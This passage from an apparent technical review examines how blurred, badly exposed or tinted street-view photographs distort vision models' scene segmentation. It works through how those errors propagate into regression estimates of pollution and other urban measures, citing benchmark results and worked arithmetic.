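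That paper uses the vision model itself to score a photograph's quality. An object detector attaches a confidence value to every object it finds, and the score is the average of these values. This is easy to calculate, but it ignores everything the detector missed. If fog hides nine cars and the tenth is close and clear, the score may still be high. An empty street with nothing to detect has no score.

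In *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025) damaged each of 10,000 ordinary photographs in 250 ways, using ten types of degradation at different strengths. They damaged some versions evenly and others mainly in the important region or mainly in the background. They then ran 75 vision models on the resulting 2.5 million images. Each model either named the main object in a photograph, detected objects, or outlined each object (instance segmentation).

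Wang and colleagues calculated two labels for every damaged image. Consistency measures how closely the models' answers match the ones they gave for the undamaged original, and accuracy measures how closely the answers match the truth. Both are averages over the models, with better models given more weight, and a composite score combines them. To check that the labels did not depend on the choice of models, the researchers repeatedly split the models into two groups and compared the composite scores from each group. The correlation between the two groups' scores was 0.91 for naming objects and 0.96 for the other two tasks.

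They then compared existing quality scores with these labels. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Score | Needs the original? | Naming | Detection | Outlining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (pixel differences) | Yes | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| SSIM (local structure) | Yes | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| DISTS (neural network features) | Yes | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
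| HyperIQA (trained on human ratings) | No | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| MANIQA (trained on human ratings) | No | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| ViT-small (trained on the new labels) | No | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| RA-MIQA (trained on the new labels) | No | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

RA-MIQA, Wang and colleagues' own model, extends ViT-small, a standard network, with a part that looks for damaged regions. ViT-small alone does nearly as well for detection and outlining, so most of the improvement there comes from training on the new labels. The comparison favours both networks, because they were trained on different photographs from the same database, and the older scores were not. Still, SSIM sometimes differed sharply from the models' actual performance. It gave one evenly damaged image only 0.315, although the models handled it almost perfectly (0.978). It gave another image, damaged mainly in the important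 region, 0.811, although the models scored only 0.046.

For street-view work, the "Needs the original?" column matters as much as the correlations. A researcher with a blurred Mapillary photograph has no sharp version to compare it with, so only the last four scores can be used as filters.

RA-MIQA has other limits as a filter. The ten types of damage include neither overexposure nor colour casts. For the outlining task, its correlation was 0.84 on motion blur but 0.75 on darkness and 0.68 on fog. It was also weaker when the damage was mainly in the background (0.73) than when it was spread evenly (0.87). In a street scene, much of what feeds the regression, such as road, sky, walls and trees, is background in this sense. A version trained for naming objects predicted quality for detection poorly (0.54), so RA-MIQA may not transfer well to semantic segmentation either, which none of the 75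 models performed. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of compressed images that found only a weak link between human-oriented scores and semantic segmentation.

*Embodied Multimedia*, a 2026 tutorial, describes a Machine Preference Database of more than 2.25 million labelled samples, in which conventional scores again correlate poorly with how well models perform.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ML-CLIPSim*, built a harder test by pairing damaged versions of the same photograph with almost equal PSNR, a measure of pixel damage. They ran both versions through several classification, detection and segmentation models and recorded which version changed each model's output less. Their new score compares the features that the image network CLIP extracts from the original and the damaged photograph. It agreed with the majority of models in 82.8% of pairs, compared with 80.4% for LPIPS,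 an older score that imitates human judgement, and 62.0% for PSNR.

The gap between human and machine quality therefore looks much smaller here than in Wang and colleagues' results. LPIPS had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the models' votes, against 0.79 for ML-CLIPSim, whereas Wang and colleagues measured only 0.32 to 0.53 for LPIPS. One likely reason is that choosing between two versions of one photograph is easier than ranking damaged versions of thousands of different ones. Filtering street-view images requires the harder kind of ranking, and ML-CLIPSim cannot do it because it needs the original of each photograph. It could help researchers who deliberately damage good photographs to measure how much the damage affects a model.

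None of these works tests its score on a street-view regression. Moeini and colleagues go no further than finding blur, Hou and colleagues no further than labelling images, and Wang and colleagues no further than the output of individual vision models. Ding and colleagues apply their score to image compression. Hou and Biljecki leave the effect of image quality on later analyses to future research. These works therefore don't show that photographs with better scores lead to better estimates of pollution, greenery or wealth.

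## Why degraded photographs produce misclassified scenes

A segmentation network computes a score for every class at every pixel and assigns the pixel the highest-scoring class. Most networks have no label for "impossible to tell", so even a pixel in a pure white patch gets a class such as road, sky or building.

### The cues behind a label

The scores depend partly on local appearance, meaning the colour, texture and edges within a few pixels. They also depend on context, since a smooth grey surface with windows above it is more likely to be a wall than a road. Position matters too, because in pictures taken from a car the road is nearly always at the bottom and the sky at the top.

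A convolutional network, such as the widely used DeepLabV3+, extracts these cues with small kernels, which work like the blur and Laplacian kernels except that training sets their weights. The first layers respond to edges and fine patterns. Each later layer combines results from neighbouring points, so the final score of a pixel depends on a large part of the picture. A transformer-based network, such as SegFormer or Mask2Former, cuts the picture into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence the others, so distant parts of the scene can affect a label even in the early layers.

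The four defects remove different cues, but none of them changes a pixel's position.

| Defect | Lost or weakened | Mostly intact |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Fine texture, thin objects, exact borders | Colour, large shapes, layout |
| Overexposure | Texture, colour and borders inside clipped areas | Shapes of darker objects |
| Underexposure | Contrast, and any detail below the noise | Strong outlines |
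| Colour distortion | True colours | Texture, borders, shapes |

A network can also misclassify a scene when the photograph still contains enough information to identify it. As the earlier arithmetic showed, most surfaces remain distinguishable when the light is divided by four, but a network trained on well-lit pictures does not automatically compensate for the lower values. *Structure-Aware Feature Rectification with Region Adjacency Graphs for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) offers a test of this. Its method is open-vocabulary, meaning that the user types in the class names and the program matches them to parts of the picture, here with CLIP.

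The results are in mean intersection over union (mIoU), the standard segmentation score. For one class, the IoU is the number of pixels that the prediction and the truth share, divided by the number that belong to either. If 200 pixels are truly road and the network labels 250 as road, 180 of them correctly, the IoU is 180 ÷ 270, or 0.67. mIoU is the average over all classes, usually given as a percentage. The table shows how many mIoU points the method lost on four collections of general photographs.

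| Change to the photographs | Points of mIoU lost |
|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Brightness × 1.8 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Blur (9 × 9 pixel kernel) | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 4.5 to 10.8 |

Darkening the photographs did far more harm than brightening them, even though multiplying pixel values by 1.8 clips every value above 141 and multiplying them by 0.4 clips none. In the worst case, the method's score fell by 10.8 points from 25.7. The researchers attribute this to their technique, which groups pixels by colour and texture, because both measures become unreliable in dark pictures. The harm a defect does therefore depends on the network as well as on the information left in the pixels.

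### Benchmarks with damaged pictures

Systematic tests of this kind began with image classification. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, several kinds of blur, fog, brightness and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C is the ImageNet photo collection with these corruptions applied. Claudio Michaelis and colleagues then applied them to other collections, including Cityscapes, to create Cityscapes-C.

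Cityscapes is the standard test for street scenes. It has 5,000 pictures taken from a car in ordinary weather, in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. Human annotators labelled every pixel. Researchers usually train on 2,975 of the pictures, test on 500 and score predictions on 19 classes.

Artificially damaging photographs is easy, and the correct labels stay valid because the scene does not change. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks' performance on such images predicts their performance in real bad conditions. They ran more than 20 networks trained on Cityscapes, including Mask2Former, on Cityscapes pictures with all 15 corruptions at severity 3, the middle level, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They also ran each network on ACDC,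 a collection of real street pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across networks.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The last figure comes from an odd comparison, because the standard brightness corruption makes a picture lighter, whereas night makes it darker. How well a network tolerates extra light may be a poor guide to how well it copes with darkness. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether artificial darkening is a good substitute for night, and no evidence on real overexposure, which is not one of ACDC's conditions.

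These correlations also reflect only which networks do better than others. They would be just as high if every network lost 10 points on artificial damage and 50 on real damage. Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) found something close to this in *Cityscape-Adverse*. They used an image-editing model to make Cityscapes pictures show night and seven other conditions, and removed by hand any test pictures in which the editing had altered the scene. They then ran six networks on the generated night scenes and on the real ones in ACDC.

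| Network | Original Cityscapes | Generated night | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETR | 77.6 | 70.3 | 38.1 |
| Mask2Former | 82.6 | 69.0 | 31.4 |
| SegFormer | 76.5 | 63.4 | 18.5 |
| ICNet | 76.3 | 61.2 | 24.6 |
| DDRNet | 80.0 | 58.9 | 10.6 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 79.6 | 47.4 | 12.2 |

The networks rank in almost the same order in both night columns, but they score 32 to 48 points lower on the real photographs. Some of that gap comes from the different cameras and places in ACDC, since Mask2Former reached only 67.5 on ACDC's clear-weather pictures, but the rest is still large. A researcher can use artificially degraded photographs to choose between networks, but should expect the networks to score lower on real photographs than in the test.

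### Blur, darkness and glare

*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* reports scores for Cityscapes images at three strengths of blur and low light. The blur is horizontal, with kernels of 7, 15 and 25 pixels. For low light, the researchers raised each pixel's brightness (as a fraction of 255) to a power of 1.6, 2.2 or 3.0, then added noise. Before noise is added, a power of 3.0 darkens a sky pixel from 240 to 213, a road pixel from 130 to 34 and a tree pixel from 60 to 3.

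| Damage | DeepLabV3+ | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 64 |
| Weak blur | 73 | 58 |
| Medium blur | 59 | 50 |
| Strong blur | 43 | 42 |
| Weak low light | 73 | 59 |
| Medium low light | 48 | 57 |
| Strong low light | 26 | 49 |

In severe low light, DeepLabV3+ lost two-thirds of its score, while Mask2Former lost less than a quarter. Under blur, the two networks scored nearly the same. Mask2Former's starting score of 64 is low compared with the 82.6 it reached in Suryanto and colleagues' test, so this was probably a weaker version, and the comparison may not hold for other versions.

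The blur in these tests is not extreme. A 25-pixel kernel covers 1.2% of the width of a full-size Cityscapes image, which is 2,048 pixels wide. In the earlier example, the lamp post smeared across 2% of the picture's width and the façade across 0.5%. The façade's blur falls between the weak and medium settings.

Ahmed, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *CAM-Seg*, report much greater tolerance of blur. Their network, also trained on Cityscapes, lost almost no accuracy with kernels of up to 35 pixels and declined clearly only at about 151. The two results may be closer than they look, partly because CAM-Seg takes images of 768 by 768 pixels. If the blur came before the resizing, a 35-pixel blur would have shrunk to about 13 pixels. The accuracy measure was also different (average precision). Raising or lowering brightness by up to 25% made no real difference, and changes of 50% did slight harm,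 but Ahmed and colleagues add that the network struggles in extreme darkness.

There is less evidence on strong light. When Suryanto and colleagues used an editing model to add sunshine to images, the scores of their six networks fell by 23.2 points on average, compared with 17.1 for night. But the model also added hard shadows and made the greens more vivid, so the drop cannot be attributed to overexposure alone.

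The BRAVO challenge, a 2024 competition for robust street-scene segmentation, included 308 Cityscapes scenes with artificial lens flare. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) covers several entries that use DINOv2, a large network pretrained on a vast collection of unlabelled pictures. The largest DINOv2 scored 73.2 on flare with a simple final layer, but only 53.9 with a Mask2Former decoder as its final stage.

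Unlike mIoU, these scores also measure whether a network's confidence is high where its labels are right and low where they are wrong. In plain mIoU, averaged over five of the challenge's six sets of pictures, the Mask2Former version was slightly better, at 78.2 against 77.6. Class shares use only the labels, so the entry with the poor flare score might serve a street-view study just as well, unless the researcher wants to use the confidence values to find doubtful pixels. The challenge did not score the pixels under the brightest part of each flare, so its results show how flare affects the rest of the picture but not the washed-out part.

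### How much colour matters

CAM-Seg performed badly when colours were changed. Ahmed and colleagues write that removing all colour "significantly reduces" its quality, and that shifting the hue led it to confuse objects with similar colours. In Zhong and colleagues' examples from Guangzhou, however, the class shares for tinted photographs were fairly accurate.

Part of the explanation is that a tint can keep colours distinct, whereas a loss of colour can make them look alike. In greyscale, the red brick (160, 80, 60) and green leaf (60, 120, 50) from the earlier examples become 102 and 94, which are hard to tell apart. Behind the tinted car window, they become (128, 72, 60) and (48, 108, 50). Both colours are wrong, but their red values still differ by 80, so the border between them stays clear.

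The loss from removing colour also seems smaller than "significantly" suggests. Ahmed and colleagues report in their abstract that CAM-Seg keeps about 90% of its normal accuracy when saturation and hue change. Zhong and colleagues base their claim on example images, where a loss of that size could easily go unnoticed.

Networks also differ in how much they depend on colour. In the CLIP-based test, greyscale caused the smallest loss of the four defects, 1.1 to 2.1 points. One likely reason is that CLIP learned from a huge variety of web pictures, many without colour, whereas CAM-Seg learned segmentation only from Cityscapes street images.

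A second experiment in *Structure-Aware Feature Rectification with Region Adjacency Graphs for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* tested this dependence by randomly shifting the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the pictures. The method's mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 35.2 to 30.4 when it grouped regions by colour alone, but only from 36.7 to 35.8 when it also used texture. Texture remains visible when colours shift, so a network that uses both cues can still rely on it.

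Suryanto and colleagues' autumn scenes fit this too. Recolouring the leaves and adding fallen ones lowered DeepLabV3+'s score by 32.9 points but Mask2Former's by only 8.8. The editing model sometimes gave the leaves unrealistic textures and turned people orange, so the images differed in more than colour. Researchers who want to keep tinted photographs should therefore test their own network, for instance by tinting a few hundred good photographs and comparing the class shares before and after.

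### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on a larger and more varied set of pictures seems to help most. In the BRAVO challenge, a small DINOv2 reached an average mIoU of 66.5. A network with the same size and final layer, but pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet collection, reached 44.9. Larger versions of DINOv2 reached 71.7, 75.9 and 77.6. Vu and colleagues do not separate out how much of the gap already exists on undamaged pictures, so these figures overstate the gain in robustness by an unknown amount.

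Among the newest segmentation models, Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines the object at a point the user marks, and its successor SAM 3 finds and outlines whatever a short phrase describes. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) found that SAM's outlines on Cityscapes got only slightly worse under reduced contrast and fog up to severity 3. However, outlining a region is easier than identifying its class, and calculating each class's share of an image requires the class labels.

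*ActiveSAM* (Tran and Shen, 2026) builds on SAM 3 to assign a class to every pixel without further training. Under noise, blur, JPEG compression and fog, it kept high accuracy, while methods based on CLIP degraded severely.

*ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same contrast on aerial and drone pictures with six kinds of damage. The score of its SAM 3 method fell from 57.3 on clean pictures to an average of 54.7 on damaged ones, and to 54.4 under motion blur. An older SAM 3 method lost 2.0 points. Of three CLIP-based methods, one lost 16.9 points, but the other two lost only 3.5 and 4.3, so CLIP's weakness is less general than the *ActiveSAM* result implies. ActiveSAM scored higher on the damaged pictures (50.0) than on the clean ones (47.9), which suggests that the two tests used different settings.

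None of these tests of SAM models covers overexposure or a colour cast. The closest conditions they include are fog, reduced contrast and a dark elliptical shadow. SAM 3 is probably the safer choice for blurred street-view photographs, but its advantage on washed-out ones is only a reasonable guess.

*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* also tested Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that answers in words, on the damaged Cityscapes pictures. On clean pictures, 12% of the kinds of object it mentioned were not in the scene, and with medium blur this rose to 20%. It failed to mention at least one safety-critical kind of object, such as pedestrians or traffic signs, in 72% of the clean pictures and 86% of the strongly blurred ones. Because its error rates are high even on clean pictures, sharp photographs alone would not make its answers reliable.

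### Which classes fail first

mIoU gives every class the same weight, however few pixels it covers, so it is a poor guide to class shares. With medium low light, DeepLabV3+ scored 48, and with strong blur it scored 43. These look like similar failures. But the IoU for buses was 18 in low light and 47 under blur, while for poles it was 46 in low light and 23 under blur.

The next table gives DeepLabV3+'s IoU for eleven of the 19 classes at the strongest settings. The published results only number the classes, so the names are inferred from the usual Cityscapes order, which fits the scores.

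| Class | Clean | Strong blur | Strong low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 98 | 84 | 82 |
| Sky | 93 | 67 | 70 |
| Building | 91 | 73 | 56 |
| Vegetation | 92 | 76 | 44 |
| Car | 93 | 76 | 41 |
| Pavement | 84 | 39 | 33 |
| Wall | 70 | 29 | 18 |
| Pole | 69 | 23 | 21 |
| Truck | 79 | 57 | 3 |
| Bus | 88 | 47 | 0 |
| Rider | 51 | 4 | 1 |

Blur most harms the recognition of thin and small objects, as expected from the earlier pixel arithmetic. Darkness also makes models miss large vehicles. A bus in the dark is a large, smooth, dark shape that probably blends into the buildings behind it.

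These classes matter in a regression. In Yuan and colleagues' formula for nitrogen dioxide in Amsterdam, the wall share had the largest coefficient of the three street-view classes, and wall is among the classes that fail early under both kinds of damage. In Suryanto and colleagues' tests, the IoU for walls, averaged over six networks, also fell, from 59.4 to 41.1 in generated night scenes and to 26.6 in generated sunny scenes. For terrain, the Cityscapes class that includes grass, it fell from 64.8 to 45.8 and 35.5, respectively.

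An IoU also limits how far a class share can be wrong. Let A be the true area of a class and P the predicted area. The overlap cannot be larger than either area, and the union cannot be smaller than either. It follows that

IoU × A ≤ P ≤ A ÷ IoU

With an IoU of 0.82, a true road share of 25% could be predicted as anything from 20.5% to 30.5%. With an IoU of 0.33, the predicted pavement share could be anywhere from a third of its true value to three times that value. These limits apply to the average share over all test pictures, because benchmarks pool the pixels before calculating the IoU, and the error in a single photograph can be much larger. The IoU also doesn't indicate whether a predicted share is too high or too low, because a low IoU for buses can result from missed bus pixels or from other pixels wrongly labelled as bus.

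### Does position take over?

In Guangzhou, Zhong and colleagues found roughly double the usual road share in defective photographs. By the formula above, a doubling requires a road IoU of 50% or less. Road IoU stayed at 82% or higher under the strongest blur and low light in the Cityscapes test, and still averaged 75% under generated snow, the hardest of Suryanto and colleagues' conditions. Unless the defective photographs showed more road, they must have been much worse than the benchmark pictures, or the network must have been much more sensitive to their defects.

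The network may predict the extra road because it relies on position when other visual cues disappear. Suppose that at some point in the lower half of the picture, 60% of training pictures show road, 25% show building and 15% show something else. In a sharp photograph, the point lies on a façade with windows, and that appearance is 20 times as likely for a building as for anything else. Multiplying each frequency by its likelihood gives 0.6 for road, 5 for building and 0.15 for the rest, so the probability of building is 87%. If the same façade is washed out, its appearance is equally likely for every class, so the probability of road stays at 60% and the network labels the pixel as road.

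The network would also predict road at every blank point where road is the most frequent class, even if its frequency there is only 40%. The predicted road share would therefore end up well above its average in the training pictures.

Networks may rely on where roads usually appear in an image, but the benchmarks give only hints of this. Ahmed and colleagues ran CAM-Seg on pictures from a small ground robot, whose camera sits much lower than a car's. The score for road fell from 98.1 to 40.2 and for building from 89.2 to 35.4, while sky stayed at about 96. These results fit the hypothesis, but the robot also drove through semi-urban surroundings that looked different from Cityscapes, which could explain the fall by itself.

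In 329 BRAVO scenes, random backgrounds replace the road and pavement. A large DINOv2 scored 70.4 on these scenes, close to its 72.4 on scenes with lens flare. This also suggests that other cues, possibly position, can make up for missing asphalt texture. However, the score covers all classes and the confidence values, so it does not separately measure how well the network labelled the road.

The results for sky suggest that a predictable position alone does not protect a class from misclassification. Sky is as predictable in position as road, yet in generated night images its average IoU fell from 94.9 to 61.1, while road's fell only from 98.2 to 91.9. A dark sky still has an appearance, which misleads the model, so position may determine the prediction only when a region is blank, not when it merely looks unusual.

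Appearance alone could also produce the extra road. Blur makes a façade smooth, and smooth grey surfaces in training pictures are mostly road. This explanation works less well for overexposed photographs, because a pure white area looks more like a cloudy sky than asphalt.

Turning a washed-out photograph upside down and segmenting it again would separate the two explanations. The road label would stay at the bottom of the frame, where the sky now is, if the model relies on position, but would move to the top with the road pixels if it relies on appearance.

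## How the error reaches the prediction and grows with the share of bad photographs

The regression model receives only the average class shares for the location, regardless of why the network labels too much of a washed-out photograph as road. Bad photographs can therefore harm the prediction only by shifting those averages, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the shift.

### From one bad photograph to the prediction

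The feature shift, d, is the class share that the vision model reads from a bad photograph minus the share it would read from a good photograph of the same scene. The low-quality share, p, is the fraction of a location's photographs that are bad. If the good photographs have an average share of x and the bad ones an average of x + d, the overall average is

(1 − p) × x + p × (x + d) = x + p × d

A linear model with a coefficient of b on that class then errs by b × p × d.

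Suppose b is 20 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide per cubic metre for each unit of road share, and the vision model estimates a true road share of 0.30 as 0.65 in every bad photograph. The estimate is slightly more than double the true share, as in Zhong and colleagues' examples, and the difference, d, is 0.35.

| Low-quality share | Average road share | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.335 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
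| 0.2 | 0.370 | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.405 | 2.1 | 4.41 |

Tripling the share of bad photographs triples the error and multiplies the squared error by nine.

How much this added error matters depends on the size of the model's existing errors. Zhong and colleagues' random forest for nitrogen dioxide had a mean squared error of 17.9, which already includes any harm from their own bad photographs, so it is only a rough baseline. If the added error is unrelated to the existing errors, the mean squared errors add, and the total rises by 3%, 11% and 25% in the three rows. The mean absolute error rises by only about 12% in the last row, assuming the existing errors follow a bell curve.

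The error also scales with the coefficient. With the coefficient of 11.6 that Yuan and colleagues found for road share in Amsterdam, the error at p = 0.3 would be 1.2 micrograms, about 5% of the 23.3 micrograms they measured on the median stretch of road.

The d in the formula is an average over all the photographs that a detector flags. A tinted photograph whose class shares are nearly correct counts towards p but adds almost nothing to the error. Two locations with the same share of low-quality photographs can therefore have very different errors.

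### Extra road replaces something else

Class shares add up to one, so if the road share is 0.35 too high, the other shares are 0.35 too low in total. If the formula includes several classes, the error is p × (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …), where the shifts d sum to zero across all classes.

If the formula also has coefficients of 10 on building share and −15 on sky share, as in the made-up formula at the beginning, the result depends on what the false road covers.

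| What the extra road replaces | Shift in prediction per bad photograph | Error at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Trees (not in the formula) | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Sky | 12.25 | 2.45 |

Replacing buildings with road does the least harm, because both raise the formula's pollution estimate. Losing sky adds to the error, because sky lowers the estimate.

The same constraint applies wherever people divide a fixed total. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, a paper about players who split their resources among three accounts, notes that an increase in one part forces the others down, which produces negative correlations on its own. A negative correlation between road and building shares may therefore reveal little about streets. The constraint also makes individual coefficients hard to interpret. In a linear formula that includes every class,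 adding 5 to all the coefficients and subtracting 5 from the constant changes no prediction. It doesn't change the error from bad photographs either, because the shifts in the shares sum to zero, so only the differences between coefficients matter.

### What refitting absorbs

The formula so far was fitted to good photographs and then applied to a mixture of good and bad ones, but researchers usually fit it to the same kind of mixture. If a fifth of the photographs are bad at every location and each adds 0.35 to the road share, every average is 0.07 too high. Fitting then lowers the formula's constant by 1.4, and the predictions are the same as with good photographs.

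This also works if a bad photograph always gives the same reading. Suppose the network gives a washed-out picture a road share of 0.65 whatever the street looks like, as it might if it relies on position. With p = 0.2, the average becomes 0.8x + 0.13. Fitting raises the coefficient from 20 to 25 and lowers the constant by 3.25. For a true share of 0.30, the average is 0.37, and 25 × 0.37 − 3.25 gives 6.0, the same as 20 × 0.30. The only loss is that fewer useful photographs contribute to the average.

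Refitting can't correct for variation in p between places. Suppose low-quality shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are equally common. The fit corrects for the average of 0.2, which leaves errors of −0.7, 0 and +0.7. The mean squared error from this source falls from 2.29 to 0.33, a reduction of six-sevenths. But because the refitted formula corrects for the average amount of false road everywhere, it predicts too little pollution at the cleanest locations, where there is less false road than usual. The squared error therefore grows as b²p²d² for a formula fitted to good photographs, but with the distance from the average low-quality share for a refitted one.

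Defects may also be more common on certain kinds of street. For example, open roads get more low sun, and tunnels are dark. Road wrongly detected in these photographs could then indicate the type of street and even improve the predictions, but only if photographs elsewhere have the same defects on the same kinds of street.

In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) studied what happens to medical prediction models when measurements differ between fitting and use, for example when one clinic weighs patients and another asks them their weight. The researchers simulated models that predict whether a patient has a condition. They fitted each model to 2,000 simulated patients, tested it on 2,000 others and varied the measurement error in both groups.

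The main measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 if predicted risks are spread as widely as they should be. When the measurements had the same random error in fitting and in use, the slope was 1.00, however large the error. When they were noisier in use than in fitting, the median slope was 0.38, so the predictions were far too extreme. When they were cleaner in use, it was 3.1, so the predictions were much too close to the average. Yet the cleaner measurements raised the chance that the model gave a sick patient a higher risk than a healthy one from 0.66 to 0.75.

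For street-view work, this suggests that a researcher who fits a formula to unfiltered photographs and then filters only the new ones could rank streets better but get their pollution levels wrong. The same could happen with a formula fitted to Google's images and applied to Mapillary's. The effect would probably be smaller than in these simulations, where the measurement error ranged from half to twice the real variation between patients.

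### Random misreadings flatten the slope

Misreadings do not all go the same way. Blur might turn pavement into road in one photograph and road into pavement in the next. If such errors average zero and have nothing to do with the true share, they have a well-known effect on a linear model, which McCoy, Wooten and Peterson (2026), in *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data*, set out as the starting point for their own method. The fitted slope tends towards λ × b instead of b, where

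λ = σₓ² ÷ (σₓ² + σₑ²)

Here σₓ² is the variance of the true values between places and σₑ² is the variance of the errors. Statisticians call λ the reliability ratio and call the flattening attenuation. The line flattens because some of the highest measured road shares are too high by chance. Pollution in those places is closer to average than the measured shares imply, which pulls the line down at that end. The opposite happens at the low end.

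According to *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), the slope flattens by about 10% if the errors are a third as large as the true variation, and by half if they are equally large. Errors in the measured pollution add scatter but do not flatten the slope.

For averaged class shares, σₑ² depends on the number of photographs. Suppose each bad photograph misreads the road share by 0.25, up or down at random. With N photographs per location, σₑ² is p × 0.25² ÷ N. If true road shares vary between places with a standard deviation of 0.05, a true slope of 20 becomes:

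| Low-quality share | 24 photographs per location | 5 photographs per location |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.1 | 13.3 |
| 0.2 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 15.2 | 8.0 |

If the new photographs are as unreliable as the old ones, the flatter slope gives a smaller expected squared error than the true one, because the steeper true slope would turn each misreading into a larger error in the prediction. McCoy and colleagues also found that correcting for noisy inputs can make predictions worse. They tested a model made of many decision trees that also estimates the true values behind the inputs. It recovered the underlying relationship better than the standard version, but when predicting how many days 375 transplant patients took to recover blood cell production, its mean squared error was 19.5, against 19.1 for the standard version. Attenuation mainly matters to someone who wants to know how strongly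 road share and pollution are related, or who plans to use the formula on better photographs.

A vision model's mistakes often violate the assumption behind λ, because they depend on what is in the picture. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) proves that the bias need not be attenuation when a regression's inputs are predictions. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) notes that error in variables taken from satellite maps often pushes a slope towards zero but sometimes pushes it away. The washed-out photographs that the model always read as 0.65 road steepened the slope from 20 to 25. A researcher who knows only that some photographs are bad therefore can't tell whether the fitted slope is too steep or too flat.

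### A random forest responds in steps

A decision tree splits its inputs at thresholds, so a small shift in an input may leave the prediction unchanged, while a slightly larger one may change it a lot. Suppose a tree predicts 4 micrograms more when the road share exceeds 0.35. In the running example, the average road share rises from 0.30 to 0.335, 0.37 and 0.405 for p = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the tree's errors are 0, 4 and 4 micrograms.

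Averaging over many trees smooths these steps, but the error still rises unevenly. If 10 of 100 such trees have their threshold between 0.30 and 0.335, another 50 between 0.335 and 0.37, and another 15 between 0.37 and 0.405, the error is 0.4 at 0.335, 2.4 at 0.37 and 3.0 at 0.405. Such steps might contribute to the "wavy" rise in error that Zhong and colleagues measured in Guangzhou as the share of low-quality photographs grew.

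A forest also limits the effect of extreme readings. Each tree outputs an average of pollution values from its training data, so the forest can't predict more than the highest value it learned from. A road share of 0.95 has the same effect as any other share above the highest threshold, whereas a linear formula keeps adding 20 per unit of road share.

McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in forests too, random errors in the inputs distort both the predictions and the apparent importance of each variable. In one of their own simulations, the true outcome jumped from −1 to 1 at a single point. A standard tree model trained on noisy inputs instead predicted a gradual rise, with values around 0 near the jump, because the noise obscured which side a location was on.

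### Which errors averaging removes

Averaging more photographs reduces independent random errors in proportion to the square root of the number of photographs. It does not reduce the shift p × d, where p is the share of bad photographs and d is the average error each one adds. If the model overestimates the road share by 0.35 in a fifth of the photographs, the average is 0.07 too high whether there are 20 photographs or 20,000.

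Kaizhen Tan's *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* measured both kinds of error in scores from vision-language models. It used repeated Google captures of 435 places in Boston, Seattle, San Francisco, Oakland and Los Angeles where human annotators had found no substantial redevelopment between 2007 and 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored every image from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities, such as safety, wealth, greenery and pavement condition.

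Across 4,648 pairs of consecutive photographs, the scores differed by 0.80 points on average, two-thirds of the 1.19-point difference between different places in the same city. Part of the 0.80 came from the scoring, because changing only the order of the twelve questions moved the scores by 0.53 points. Tan averaged over several question orders and estimated that about half of the variance came from the scoring and half from the photographs.

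The study also gives a direct estimate of λ for a single image, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between places. It was 0.58 on average, 0.80 for greenery and 0.40 for pavement condition. The slope of a regression with single-image scores as its input would shrink to roughly those fractions of its true value. Averaging four photographs with independent errors would raise the average λ from 0.58 to about 0.85. The scores at each place spanned a median of 11 years, so some of the variation could reflect small real changes, and the true λ may be higher.

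Tan then tried to predict the score changes from six pixel statistics that measure haze, contrast, saturation, brightness, sharpness and the share of nearly saturated pixels. These closely resemble the tests for blur and wrong exposure. The strongest correlation between any statistic and any score was 0.19. For ten of the twelve qualities, a machine-learning model that combined all six statistics with the season and the time between photographs did worse than guessing the average change. Its best R² was 0.075, for greenery, although a perfect predictor could have reached about 0.5.

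This result suggests that correcting for the effect of image quality with a formula would be difficult. But Google's images contain few severe defects, so the result mostly concerns small differences among acceptable photographs. A sharpness test might still detect a severely blurred one.

To study stronger damage, Tan altered 150 good photographs from 109 cities in 16 ways, including motion blur, poor focus, wrong exposure, wrong white balance, fog and rain. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored the altered photographs. With each type of damage at the strength where it had the most effect, the shift in score was statistically distinguishable from zero in 119 of 192 combinations of damage type and scored quality. In 116 of those 119, the street scored worse.

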